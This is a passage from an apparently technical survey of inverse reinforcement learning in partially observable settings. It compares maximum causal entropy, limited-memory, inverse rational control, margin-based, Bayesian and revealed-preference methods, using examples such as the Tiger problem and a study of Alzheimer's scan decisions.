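The method handles problems too big for SARSOP, and speed matters because the learner must plan again after every change to the weights. But memory seems to matter least in these big problems. In Avoid, a memoryless policy does as well as one based on beliefs, and the larger version of Evade has 18,383 possible observations, about one for every two states. The results show that the method scales when the latest observation is a good guide to action, but they are weaker evidence that it scales to problems like the mechanic's, where one test result means little without the others.

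Memory also makes the method slower. Ten memory states raised the time for Maze from 0.1 to 2 seconds, and five raised the time for Rocks from 12 to 98 seconds. The memory updates were also restricted. If any memory state could follow any other, five states would multiply the number of transitions in Rocks by about 25, but the enlarged problem has only nine times as many. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how the memory can change, and modeling a person would require a reason for that choice.

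### Learning from demonstrations

For the inverse problem, the learner received ten demonstrations per test problem from one of two simulated experts. One expert saw the true state, while the other had the same observations as the learner and 15 memory states. With either expert, the learner's policy was limited to the observations and had at most 10 memory states.

In Maze, learning from the expert that saw everything reduced the learner's return by 57% if it had no memory and by 18% if it had 10 memory states. With a task specification (avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9), the choice of expert made little difference. Except with a memoryless policy and no task specification, the method also did better than a version of generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish it from the demonstrator. In Avoid, the learner made little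 progress without the specification.

Djeumou and colleagues also tested the method on a ground robot in a realistic simulator, again with 10 demonstrations. The learned policies completed the task and behaved much like the expert.

All of these comparisons are based on how the learner acts, and none includes how close the inferred weights came to the true ones. There is good reason to doubt that a learner that acts well has also inferred accurate weights. In Maze, the expert with 15 memory states earns 47.83, and the best policy that the planner found with 10 memory states earns 46.32. A policy that matched the expert's feature totals would also earn 47.83, so if 46.32 is the most that 10 memory states can earn, no policy with 10 memory states can meet the matching condition.

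The learner's objective then has no minimum. Scaling up the true weights keeps improving it, because the demonstrator earns more reward than any available policy can. The weights the learner returns therefore depend on when it stops. The policy may still be good, since very large weights make the modelled demonstrator nearly optimal. Even with unlimited memory, no available policy could match the expert that sees everything, which earns 48.22.

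It is hard to tell from the same experiments how much the learner gained from the demonstrations when it also had a specification. In Maze, the specification is to stay out of the traps, and one of the three reward features captures this in a slightly different form, so the learner can substitute one for the other. In an appendix, Djeumou and colleagues removed the demonstrations, and the specification and the true penalty for taking time were enough to reach a return of 47.83, the same as SARSOP's.

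A fair test of reward inference would use demonstrators whose memory limit the learner knows and shares. It would compare the inferred weights with the true ones, or test the learner in a new maze with the same reward. When the memory limits match, the learner can attain the demonstrators' feature totals, but there may still be no weights that make the recorded policy the best one, as in the forgotten-bit example.

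### Working out what someone remembers

If the learner doesn't know the demonstrator's memory limit, the record can help identify it. A Tiger player who remembers only the last two growls and opens a door as soon as they agree listens an average of 2.4 times per opened door and picks the right door 95% of the time. A player who waits until one side leads by two growls listens 2.7 times and is right 97% of the time. From these averages alone, the first player looks like a slightly less careful version of the optimal one.

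The player's limited memory shows in how it responds to the order of the growls. After a single growl from the right, the player listens. After growls from the left, the right and the right again, it opens the left door. The belief is the same in both cases, 85% that the tiger is on the right, so a learner that assumes perfect recall cannot explain the difference with any reward. It has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake, however regularly the player makes it.

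These players differ in how their memory changes when a left growl is followed by a right one. One player's count returns to zero, while the other player now remembers only the right growl. The number of memory states doesn't distinguish them, because a controller with four memory states can represent either player. A learner can fit the controller's two rules directly to the record and compare how well different memory structures predict the actions. But the number of probabilities to estimate grows with the square of the number of memory states, so short records are only enough to fit small controllers.

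Recent work addresses parts of this problem. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) is about the least memory an imitator needs, a question that arises before any reward is inferred. For planning, *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) covers the limits and design of controllers with finite memory, and *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses deep learning to find them. Better planners like these could replace the sequence of linear programmes once someone adds the entropy term.

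*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) puts the memory in the reward. A reward machine is a small automaton that makes the reward depend on what has already happened, much as a task specification does. Behaviour that depends on the past therefore has another possible explanation. A mechanic who never repeats a test may remember the first result, or may work for a customer who refuses to pay for the same test twice. To distinguish these explanations, the learner would need a case where they lead to different actions, such as one where the customer pays for everything and the part could have failed since the first test.

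## Random choice or noisy perception

Even a demonstrator with a perfect memory may act differently after the same recorded history. In the maximum causal entropy model, the history fixes only the probabilities of the actions, and the demonstrator picks one at random. Researchers who study movement and foraging often attribute the variation to noisy senses and muscles instead. A Tiger player, for example, may hear the same growl differently from one game to the next and respond sensibly each time to what they heard. The learner can't record how the recorded growl sounded to the player.

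### One growl, two explanations

Over many games of the one-growl version of Tiger, the player trusts the growl and opens the door on the other side 77% of the time.

The player may hear every growl correctly and then choose with some randomness. In that case, at λ = 1, the difference Δ between the rewards for the prize and the tiger is 1.73, as before. Alternatively, the player may mistake left for right in 23% of games and always trust the growl they think they heard. This explanation predicts exactly the same choices but allows Δ to be any positive number, because a player who never chooses at random makes the same choice whether the prize is small or large.

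The truth could also lie in between. Let m be the share of growls the player mishears, and q the probability that they trust what they heard. The record requires

(1 − m) q + m (1 − q) = 0.77

and the exponential choice rule gives

log( q / (1 − q) ) = 0.7 (1 − 2m) Δ

The factor 1 − 2m appears because players who know they mishear growls should rely on them less. The table gives the solutions to these equations for four values of m, along with the predicted results of three further experiments.

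| Growls misheard | Inferred Δ | Trusts a growl too loud to mishear | Trusts a growl when all rewards double | Picks the same door twice after one growl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 | 77% | 92% | 65% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 89% | 87% | 73% |
| 20% | 7.0 | 99% | 80% | 91% |
| 23% | no upper limit | 100% | 77% | 100% |

Every row fits the original record exactly, so a learner who assumes perfect hearing could underestimate the player's stakes by a factor of four or more.

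### Inverse rational control

Inverse rational control assumes that the demonstrator does what is best according to their own model of the world, which may be wrong, and estimates that model together with the reward. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tests the method on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears inside the boxes, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The animal loses 0.3 of a food reward each time it opens a box and 0.2 each time it moves. It believes that food comes and goes faster than it does.

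In this version the learner records the lights as well as the actions. It still can't compute the animal's beliefs exactly, because Wu and colleagues divide the beliefs into bins and let them drift at random between neighbouring bins. The learner therefore alternates between two steps. It calculates the probability of each sequence of beliefs, given the record and its current guess at the parameters, then adjusts the parameters to make those beliefs and the recorded actions more probable.

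Most of the variation still comes from random choice. A strictly optimal animal would give many recorded actions a probability of zero, so Wu and colleagues use the exponential rule with a temperature of 0.2, but they don't add the entropy of later choices to the Q-values. The method came close to the animal's true parameters using 5,000 time steps. The remaining errors offset one another because the estimated animal was too optimistic about finding food but also assigned too large a penalty to opening a box. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) extends the approach to simulated neural activity, again with the animal's observations recorded.

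Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, make the noise private. In their task a firefly blinks once on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to judge its own speed from the way the ground streams past. The learner records where the agent is and how it steers, but not what it senses. To find the probability of the actions, the learner has to add up everything the agent might have sensed:

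P(A || S) = Σ_{o_1…o_T} Π_t P(o_t | s_t) P(a_t | h_t)

Here h_t contains the private observations up to time t. The sum is outside the product because an early misjudgement of speed stays in the agent's belief and affects all its later steering.

With continuous observations the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Kwon and colleagues draw 50 sequences of observations and beliefs that fit the record under the current parameters. They then adjust the parameters to increase the average over these samples of

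Σ_t [ log P(o_t | s_t) + log P(a_t | b_t) ]

and draw new samples. An earlier version by Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), under the same title, used only the single most probable observation at each step, which is simpler but leaves out the misperceptions that the method is supposed to explain.

Each change to the parameters would normally require solving the forward problem again. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by training one neural network for the whole family of possible agents. The network takes the parameters and the belief as inputs, and every training episode uses a new set of parameters. The learner can then change the parameters and get the new policy immediately. A maximum causal entropy learner could do the same with its reward weights if the network were trained on soft values.

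With 500 trajectories of 5 to 15 steps each, the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. The simulated agents belonged to the family that the network had learned, so the test shows that the estimation works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show whether real animals behave like any member of that family.

### Keeping track of someone else's belief

Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, object that the maximum causal entropy approach attributes all of a person's variability to a random policy, although biologists know that much of it comes from the senses and muscles and can measure how large these sources are. Feature-matching methods also estimate only the reward, when a scientist may want to know how well someone sees. Most of these methods also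 need a record of the actions, which for a moving arm are signals to the muscles that nobody has recorded.

Motor noise and random choice also predict different behavior. Under the exponential rule, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A shaky hand is just as shaky when a mistake would be serious, so a careful person has to plan around it, for example by moving more gently.

The learner in this method sees only the states, such as the path of a hand. It can't predict the next state from the current one alone, because the next movement depends on where the person thinks their hand is. But the state and the person's belief together do determine the probabilities of the next state and belief. The learner therefore keeps its own probability distribution over what the person believes, and at each step it

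1. predicts the next state and the next belief together;
2. scores the parameters by how probable they made the state that came next;
3. uses that state to update its distribution over the person's belief.

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, had done this for linear systems. The 2023 method handles nonlinear systems by approximating them as linear around the recorded path and treating all the distributions as Gaussian. Each estimate takes 30 to 150 seconds on a single processor core. The approximation would probably fail for the Tiger player, whose belief is split between two doors rather than Gaussian.

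Straub and colleagues simulated 100 agents in each of four tasks, with 50 trajectories per agent. They estimated the motor noise, the observation noise, and two costs. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

| Task | Tracking the agent's belief | Maximum causal entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
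| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The differences are large, but the baseline had to use estimated actions and assumes that the agent sees the true state. The comparison therefore shows how much ignoring partial observability worsens the results. It doesn't test the model that maximises H(A || O), because that model needs a record of the agent's observations and there was none here.

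The two accounts are also compatible. In the formula for P(A || S) above, P(a_t | h_t) can be a maximum causal entropy policy, and Straub and colleagues use one. They set its temperature between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, so nearly all the variation in their simulations comes from noise in the senses and muscles.

### Needing the light or liking it

Another of their tests deals with the problem seen in the Tiger example, where the learner mistook caution for a preference for listening. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. It observes its own position with an error proportional to σ times its horizontal distance from the light, so it first goes towards the light to find out where it is, then heads for the target. An observer might conclude that the agent likes the light, a preference the model represents by a cost c for being away from it.

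Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with σ = 0.2 and no preference for the light. Their method recovered both σ and the lack of preference with estimates close to the true values. The baseline attributed the agent's detour to a preference for the bright side of the room.

A larger test in the appendix, using 100 agents that differed in σ, c and target location, gave more mixed results. The baseline failed completely to estimate σ, while the new method did fairly well. But the two methods estimated c about equally well, and the baseline was better at locating the target. The appendix suggests that c is hard to estimate because an agent that needs the light to see already goes there, so adding a liking for the light hardly changes its path. The new method can therefore separate bad eyesight from a liking for the light in the case shown in the paper, but its general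 advantage is mainly in measuring eyesight.

### Experiments that separate the accounts

The simplest experiment is to make the growls too loud to mishear. A player whose only problem was hearing will then trust every growl, while a player who already heard perfectly will still trust 77% of them. Doubling the rewards instead makes random choices rarer without changing the player's hearing, but a player might listen harder for a larger reward, so it's safer to run both experiments. The learner could also measure m directly with a hearing test, in which the player only has to report where the growl came from.

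Correlations between choices are informative too. Suppose the player hears one growl and then picks a door twice, for separate rewards, before seeing what is behind either. In the maximum causal entropy model both choices depend on the same belief but are otherwise independent, so they agree in

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65%

of games. A player who misheard the growl is wrong both times, so their choices always agree. A lasting preference for the left door would also produce agreement, but it would carry over to the next game, whereas a misheard growl stops mattering when the tiger moves.

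Playing the same recording again in a later game does not distinguish mishearing from random choice, because both predict 65% agreement between the two games if they occur independently each time. Repetition can reveal a third possibility, that the player responds consistently to something in the recording that the learner ignored, such as the length of the growl.

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, ran a test of this kind on people. Players chose between two slot machines after four plays in which they were told which machine to use. Several minutes later, without their knowledge, the same four plays and results came up again. If a player picks the machine with the lower average purely at random with probability p, the two decisions should differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A player who responds consistently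 to the results would make the same decision both times.

The 65 people in the main analysis were in between. Their decisions differed less often than random choice predicts. In Wang and Wilson's model, about 14% of the variability comes from the results the players had seen, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. The true share may be higher, because the method underestimated this component by about a third in simulations. The other 86% could be random choice, but could also come from misremembered scores or things unrelated to the game, such as where the player was looking.

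Choices also varied more when players had six free choices left than when they had one. A single fixed temperature doesn't easily explain this. In games where players had already tried each machine twice, another play of either machine would be about equally informative, so the number of later choices should make little difference to which one they pick. Both kinds of variability grew by about the same proportion, as if rewards counted for less in the longer games. A temperature estimated from short tasks may therefore not apply to long ones.

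### Noise in the reasoning

Much of people's variability may come from how they process information between sensing and choosing, rather than from their senses or the final choice. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) studied people who had to combine several ambiguous cues and found that most of their errors came from imprecise inference. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and later work and concludes that sensory noise and response noise may often be only minor sources of variability.

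In a POMDP, this would be noise in the belief update. A Tiger player might hear every growl correctly and still lose count. Louder growls wouldn't help the player, but the error would stay in the belief and affect later choices, as a misheard growl does. The random drift between bins in the foraging model allows for such noise, although Wu and colleagues introduced the drift partly for convenience.

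The review also describes a pattern that the exponential rule can't reproduce. When people see the same pair of gambles again, they reverse their choice about 25% of the time if the expected values are similar, but rarely if one gamble is plainly better. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is plainly better than a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In two studies of such pairs, people were inconsistent only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time. Yet the expected values in this example are only £1 apart, and the exponential rule predicts the same inconsistency for any pair with the same difference in expected reward. Adding independent private rewards for each action doesn't help, because it leads to the same rule. One explanation that Sanborn and colleagues discuss is that people's valuations shift from one choice to the next, but every valuation ranks the better gamble first.

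They also report that the noise in people's judgements is correlated over long stretches of time. This is a problem for both accounts in their usual form, since one draws each choice independently and the other does the same for each sensory error.

### When the learner has what the demonstrator saw

A defender of maximum causal entropy can reply that the learner often doesn't need to model hidden perceptions. If it has the demonstrator's observations, it can compute the demonstrator's beliefs directly instead of averaging over thousands of possible observations. It also doesn't have to specify how noisy the demonstrator's senses are, and a wrong noise level can distort the inferred reward as badly as ignoring the noise.

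The worst-case guarantee on log loss doesn't depend on where the randomness comes from. It covers even a player who mishears growls, because mishearing a recorded growl gives the player no extra information about the tiger. But it applies only to predictions under the conditions in which the learner collected the record. If a learner infers Δ = 1.7 for a player who mishears 20% of growls, it will predict the player's average choices well under those conditions. If someone then turns up the volume, the learner will expect the player to trust 77% of growls, but the player will trust 99%.

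The case for modelling the senses is strongest where perception is hard and scientists can measure it separately. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, fitted such a model to people performing a continuous perceptual task, which brought the results closer to those of a classical perception test. Niehues (2025) fitted models with perceptual and motor noise to several sets of human data. In every set, costs that treat errors in opposite directions differently fitted better than the usual quadratic costs, and in four cases out of five the best model included a cost for effort. So even with noise accounted for, the inferred motive depends on which cost functions the researcher tries. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, describes a task in which people's eye movements followed their changing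 beliefs about where something would happen next, rather than the image in front of them, so a record of the image alone would not explain those movements.

When a mechanic reads test results off a screen, the job sheet contains nearly everything that matters, and random choice is a reasonable model of the occasional odd repair. A mechanic who diagnoses faults by listening to the engine is more like the firefly agent, because the sound carries information about the fault but isn't on the job sheet. The learner has to use what turned out to be wrong with the car to infer what the mechanic probably heard.

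## Margin-based, Bayesian and revealed-preference alternatives

If a mechanic always does the best thing given what the tests have shown, the learner has no randomness to explain and only needs to find a reward under which no other way of working would have done better. Ng and Russell (2000) took this approach for visible states. Choi and Kim (2011) extended it to POMDPs in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, which builds on their 2009 conference paper of the same title.

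Too many rewards pass this test, including any constant reward. Choi and Kim therefore look for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin.

### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

In the simplest case, the learner already has the demonstrator's whole policy as a finite-state controller. This can happen when engineers have written the rules of a telephone dialogue system by hand but never wrote down what the rules were supposed to achieve. If the controller takes action a_n in memory state n and moves to memory state n_o after observation o, its value is

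V(n, s) = r(s, a_n) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_n) Σ_o P(o | s′, a_n) V(n_o, s′)

For a fixed controller, V is linear in the rewards, so requiring the controller to do at least as well as an alternative imposes a linear inequality on them. A linear programme can handle thousands of these inequalities.

A POMDP has infinitely many alternative policies, so Choi and Kim check only those that depart from the controller for a single step, and only at beliefs the controller can reach. This can still be too many. In Heaven/Hell, where an agent has to ask a priest which of two places is heaven, the demonstrator's controller has 18 memory states and 11 possible observations, giving about 4.6 quadrillion one-step departures. A theorem from POMDP planning lets the learner change the response to one observation at a time, reducing the number to 3,260.

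The linear programme then maximises the sum of the margins, minus a penalty on reward size that favours setting most rewards to zero. It needs no POMDP planner, because the controller is already known.

Choi and Kim tried this on the Tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.75, for which the best policy is still to listen until one door has two more growls than the other. After an adjustment that doesn't affect behaviour, the inferred rewards were −1 for listening, −100 for the tiger and 5.68 for the prize. The prize's true value was 10, but the inferred rewards produced exactly the right policy.

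With the other two rewards fixed, a lead of two is the best rule for any prize between about 5.68 and 31.7, so the method's answer of 5.68 is at the bottom of the range. At that prize, a player with a lead of two does equally well by opening the door or listening once more. If the player's hearing accuracy fell from 85% to 84%, the inferred reward would make a lead of three the best rule, while the true reward would not. A maximum causal entropy learner would be unlikely to infer such a reward for a player who always opens at a lead of two, because its model predicts that a player facing a tie would often listen again.

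Ties also explain the method's one failure. In Rock Sample, a rover has to find out which of three rocks are valuable and collect them. The demonstrator's policy was optimal under the inferred reward, but the planner happened to return another optimal policy, which earned 13.42 less under the true reward, out of a possible 21.11.

The inferred reward can also be too specific. In a row of four cells with a recognisable goal, the true reward was given for being at the goal, whatever the agent did there. The demonstrator always moved left from the goal, so the method assigned a reward to moving left there and none to moving right.

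Choi and Kim judge their results by how well the resulting policies perform, because the distance between two sets of rewards can mislead. In the Tiger problem, changing only the reward for listening, from −1 to 3.05, gives a set of rewards numerically closer to the true set than the inferred one was, but its best policy earns only 1.02, compared with 1.93 for the true optimum. This is a fair objection to comparing reward values directly, though good performance in the original problem doesn't show that a reward would still work if the agent's hearing were slightly worse.

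### Learning from recorded beliefs

Usually the learner has only a record of actions and observations. If it knows the POMDP, it can use Bayes' rule to compute the belief at each step of the record, then average the features as before. Choi and Kim's most reliable method then proceeds as follows.

1. Find weights θ, with length at most 1, that maximise the smallest gap between θ·f̃ and θ·f_π over all policies π found so far. Here f̃ is the demonstrator's average feature totals and f_π is the policy's.
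2. Solve the POMDP for these weights and add the resulting policy to the list.
3. Repeat until the gap is close to zero, then return the weights whose policy came closest to the demonstrator's feature totals.

If the totals match closely, the learner's policy will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, even if the weights are wrong.

With 2,000 recorded paths per problem, this method matched the demonstrator's performance in four of the five test problems. In Rock Sample, it earned 20.05 with about a dozen well-chosen features and 17.83 with roughly a thousand, one for each state-action pair. A variant that compares total rewards instead of feature totals earned only −26.42 with the larger set and took more than eight hours. On average, the methods spent 79% of their time solving POMDPs, which is also the main computational burden of maximum causal entropy.

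### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Choi and Kim assume an optimal demonstrator and don't test any other kind. The Tiger problem shows how a mistake could affect the inferred reward. Suppose a player waits for a lead of two growls from the left but opens a door after a lead of only one from the right. If the reward function has one value each for listening, the prize and the tiger, both habits can be optimal only if opening and listening are equally good after one growl. That requires a prize of 31.7, so the learner would infer a prize three times too large from what may be a quirk. If the player also once opened a door before hearing anything, the only reward that would make all the choices optimal is one that treats every action alike.

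The method for recorded beliefs breaks down less visibly. The player who hears one growl, has to open a door, and trusts the growl 77% of the time finds the prize in 69% of games. Any reward that favours the prize produces a policy that finds it 85% of the time, and any reward that favours the tiger produces one that finds it 15% of the time. The method would choose a reward of the first kind, since 85% is closer to 69%. It would correctly infer that the player prefers the prize, but it couldn't estimate by how much. The maximum causal entropy model estimates the difference, Δ = 1.73 at λ = 1, entirely from the player's mistakes.

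Choi and Kim themselves suggest Bayesian and maximum entropy methods as better ways to choose among rewards. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates it using the recorded actions:

P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) · Π_t P(a_t | b_t, θ)

The last factor is usually an exponential choice rule, so a mistake makes a reward less probable without ruling it out. For example, if the learner starts with equal probabilities for Δ = 0, 2 and 6, and then sees the player trust 8 growls out of 10, the probabilities at λ = 1 become 12%, 85% and 3%. A learner that required strict optimality would have ruled out both positive values after the first mistake.

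If the choice rule uses soft values and the learner starts with no preference among rewards, the most probable θ is the maximum likelihood estimate described in earlier sections. The Bayesian learner also learns how uncertain that estimate is. This takes more computation, because the learner has to solve the forward problem for many different rewards instead of only those along one optimization path.

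### Describing decisions without a reward

For some purposes, the learner may not need to infer a reward. A hospital that wants to know why some patients got a scan late would probably learn more from what the doctor believed at each visit and how sure the doctor had to be before ordering a scan. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) estimate both directly with a method called INTERPOLE.

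The method has two parts. One is a belief update with its own transition and observation probabilities, which may differ from the real ones. The other is a decision rule that gives each action a a centre c_a in the space of beliefs and makes an action more likely the closer its centre is to the current belief:

P(a | b) ∝ exp( −η Σ_s ( b(s) − c_a(s) )² )

The number η sets how consistently the person chooses the action whose centre is nearest to their belief. The boundary between two actions is the set of beliefs equally far from both centres. With two hidden states, this boundary is a single threshold, such as being 90% sure that a patient is healthy.

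This rule is closer to the maximum causal entropy model than it looks. Expanding the square gives a term that depends only on b, which cancels between actions, and a term that is linear in b. The remainder is the exponential choice rule at λ = 1 with rewards

r(s, a) = 2η c_a(s) − η Σ_s′ c_a(s′)²

and no later decisions to plan for. INTERPOLE therefore describes a person as if every decision were the last. It can still fit people who plan ahead, because the centres absorb the value of what comes later. But it would be a mistake to read these numbers as motives. In the two-decision Tiger game, listening first has a reward of −0.1 and a soft value of about 0.26, and the fitted centres would reflect the second number. Hüyük and colleagues avoid this mistake by saying that they describe how someone effectively behaves, not what they really intend.

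Fitting is much easier without planning because the learner never has to solve a forward problem. It alternates between estimating the hidden states from the current probabilities and improving all the parameters by gradient steps, though it may stop at a local optimum.

Hüyük and colleagues applied the method to 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Every six months, a doctor decided whether to order an MRI scan. The hidden states were normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. For 6.5% of patients, the estimated belief shifted to near-certainty of deterioration immediately after a late scan, which suggests that an earlier scan would have helped. About 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the estimated belief much. All nine clinicians who saw the output preferred the belief paths to the raw records, and seven preferred decision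 boundaries to an inferred reward.

The same data provide a rare direct comparison with Bayesian reward inference. In predicting who would get a scan, INTERPOLE had an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Two Bayesian methods scored 0.51 and 0.54, and a neural network trained only to copy the doctors scored 0.61. The differences are about as large as the margins of error, and none of the methods predicted the scans well by this measure.

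Hüyük and colleagues got a clearer result from simulated doctors who thought a test missed fewer sick patients than it really did, much like the overconfident Tiger player. These doctors declared a patient healthy once they were about 90% sure. INTERPOLE recovered that threshold, while a method that first estimated the test's true accuracy put it at about 70%. This is somewhat surprising, because INTERPOLE uses the same probabilities to predict the test results and to compute the doctor's beliefs. If the doctor is wrong about the test, the best fit has to compromise between the test's true accuracy and the accuracy the doctor assumes.

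### Testing whether any reward fits

All of these methods need a record of what the demonstrator observed, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) does not. It considers problems in which the hidden state never changes and the demonstrator makes observations, at a cost, until they decide to stop and choose an action. The learner sees the true state and the final action, but not the content, accuracy or number of the observations.

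In exchange, the learner has to watch the same demonstrator in at least two settings that differ in the rewards for the final action but not in the quality or cost of observations. Economists call this kind of approach revealed preference. The first step is to test whether any rewards could explain the demonstrator's choices.

Let P_m(a | s) be how often the demonstrator ends with action a in setting m when the true state is s. The test looks for rewards r_m and total observation costs z_m that satisfy two sets of inequalities. The "no improving action switches" condition requires that replacing one final action with another would not have helped:

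Σ_s P_m(s | a) [ r_m(s, a) − r_m(s, a′) ] ≥ 0 for all a, a′ and m

The "no improving attention cycles" condition requires that the demonstrator would not have done better by gathering information as they did in another setting. In the pairwise form given by Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, it is

U_m(m) − z_m ≥ U_m(l) − z_l for all settings l and m

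where U_m(l) is the most the demonstrator could earn in setting m by using only the information that their actions in setting l reveal:

U_m(l) = Σ_a max_a′ Σ_s P(s) P_l(a | s) r_m(s, a′)

These conditions are convex in the unknown rewards and costs, so a standard solver can check them without planning over beliefs.

Here is the test applied to two short Tiger games. The player listens as often as they like, at a cost of 1 each time, then opens one door and the game ends. Choosing the right door instead of the wrong one is worth 10 in one game and 30 in the other. The best rule is to open after one growl in the 10-point game and to wait for a lead of two in the 30-point game. The learner sees only that the player picks the right door 85% of the time in one and 97% in the other. If D₁₀ and D₃₀ are the unknown stakes in the two games, and z₁₀ and z₃₀ the costs of listening, the second condition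 becomes

0.12 · D₁₀ ≤ z₃₀ − z₁₀ ≤ 0.12 · D₃₀

The learner can conclude only that the stakes in the 30-point game are at least as high as in the other. If it also knows that the player listens an average of 1 and 2.7 times in the other game and the 30-point game, respectively, and that each listen costs 1, it can conclude that D₁₀ is at most about 14 and D₃₀ is at least about 14. The true values fit these bounds, but so would D₁₀ = 5 and D₃₀ = 1,000. More settings would narrow the range.

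A failed test rules out every reward of the assumed kind. For example, if the learner knows which game has the higher stakes, and the player is more accurate in the other, the player isn't gathering information optimally. Without such knowledge, the test rejects very little. Krishnamurthy notes that a constant reward with free observations always satisfies the inequalities, so the learner should require them to hold by a positive margin.

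Passing the test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test compares the demonstrator only with their own behaviour in the other settings. A player who starts every game by listening to ten growls and ignoring them would pass, because the waste adds the same amount to z₁₀ and z₃₀. This learner also cannot distinguish a player who hears perfectly but sometimes opens the wrong door at random from one who listened less carefully, provided the mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

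The main theorem assumes that the learner knows the action frequencies exactly, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy add error bounds for finite samples. They also show how to choose a single estimate from the range, again by maximising a margin. With 100 simulated settings and ten million trials in each, the best estimate was within about 4% of the true costs. That estimate used the penalty on large costs that worked best, and identifying that penalty in this way requires knowing the true costs.

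### Gaps in the learner's record

The demonstrator may also see everything while the learner's record has gaps, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) treats as a separate problem. In a typical example, a patrolling robot knows where it is, but the learner loses sight of it when it goes behind a wall.

The simplest way to handle hidden steps is to count features only for the visible ones, as Bogert and Doshi did in 2014. This works badly if the demonstrator behaves differently out of sight. For example, if a mechanic never writes down the quick tests, a learner who counts only the entries on the job sheet will conclude that the mechanic avoids testing.

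In *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016) estimate the missing steps in demonstrations. The learner starts with a guess at the reward weights and uses it to calculate the probability of each possible sequence of missing steps. It averages the feature totals over these sequences, weighted by probability, then fits new weights by maximum entropy and repeats. The learned weights depend on the starting guess because the procedure can settle on a local optimum.

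This learner's probability distribution over hidden states describes its own uncertainty about what happened. It is not the belief b, because the demonstrator never acted on it. Using it as the demonstrator's belief would make a robot that knew exactly where it was going look hesitant whenever it was behind the wall.

A learner that doesn't know what information is missing can still estimate how much is missing. Benac and colleagues do this by measuring how much they must adjust the rewards to make each episode look near-optimal. They tested this measure on simulated agents whose routes depended on information missing from the record. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact controlled one turn, 1.1 when one fact controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts controlled one turn each. The measure therefore increases with the amount of missing information, not the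 number of decisions it affects.

They then applied it to treatments for low blood pressure in intensive care. With only the time of each decision, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding measurements that carry little information about treatment hardly changed it, but adding all 14 recorded measurements reduced it to 5.6. The adjustments also raised the share of actions the model matched from 63% to 89%. This share measures fit, not prediction, because the learner chooses each episode's adjustment after seeing that episode's actions. The size of the adjustments also depends on the temperature, so it can be compared only between analyses that use the same temperature.

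### How the approaches compare

None of these studies runs the main approaches on the same data. Hüyük and colleagues compare their method with Bayesian reward inference but not with maximum causal entropy. Straub and colleagues include a maximum causal entropy baseline, but it assumes the demonstrator sees the state. Djeumou and colleagues compare their method with adversarial imitation. The Tiger problem doesn't provide a common test either, since Choi and Kim use it to infer rewards with a discount factor of 0.75, while Delecki and colleagues use it for planning with a factor of 0.95. The table therefore compares the methods' assumptions and guarantees rather than their accuracy.

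| Approach | What the demonstrator sees | What the learner must know | Where randomness enters | Convex? | Solver needed | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy (Ziebart and colleagues) | Observations, with perfect recall | The POMDP and the observations | Choice of action | Yes | Soft values over histories or beliefs | Smallest worst-case log loss |
| Structural estimation (Chang and colleagues) | Observations, with perfect recall | Initial belief, number of hidden states, discount factor, rewards of one action | Private rewards | No | Soft values over beliefs | Approach to a flat point of the likelihood |
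| Limited memory (Djeumou and colleagues) | The state, or observations with limited memory | The POMDP and a memory size | Choice of action | No | A series of linear programmes | For fixed weights, the planning objective never falls |
| Internal model first (Reddy and colleagues) | The state, but misjudges what actions do | The real dynamics and some tasks with known goals | Choice of action | No | Soft values over states | None proved |
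| Inverse rational control (Kwon and colleagues) | Private, noisy observations | The family of possible rewards and internal models | Mainly the senses | No | A neural network trained for the whole family | None proved |
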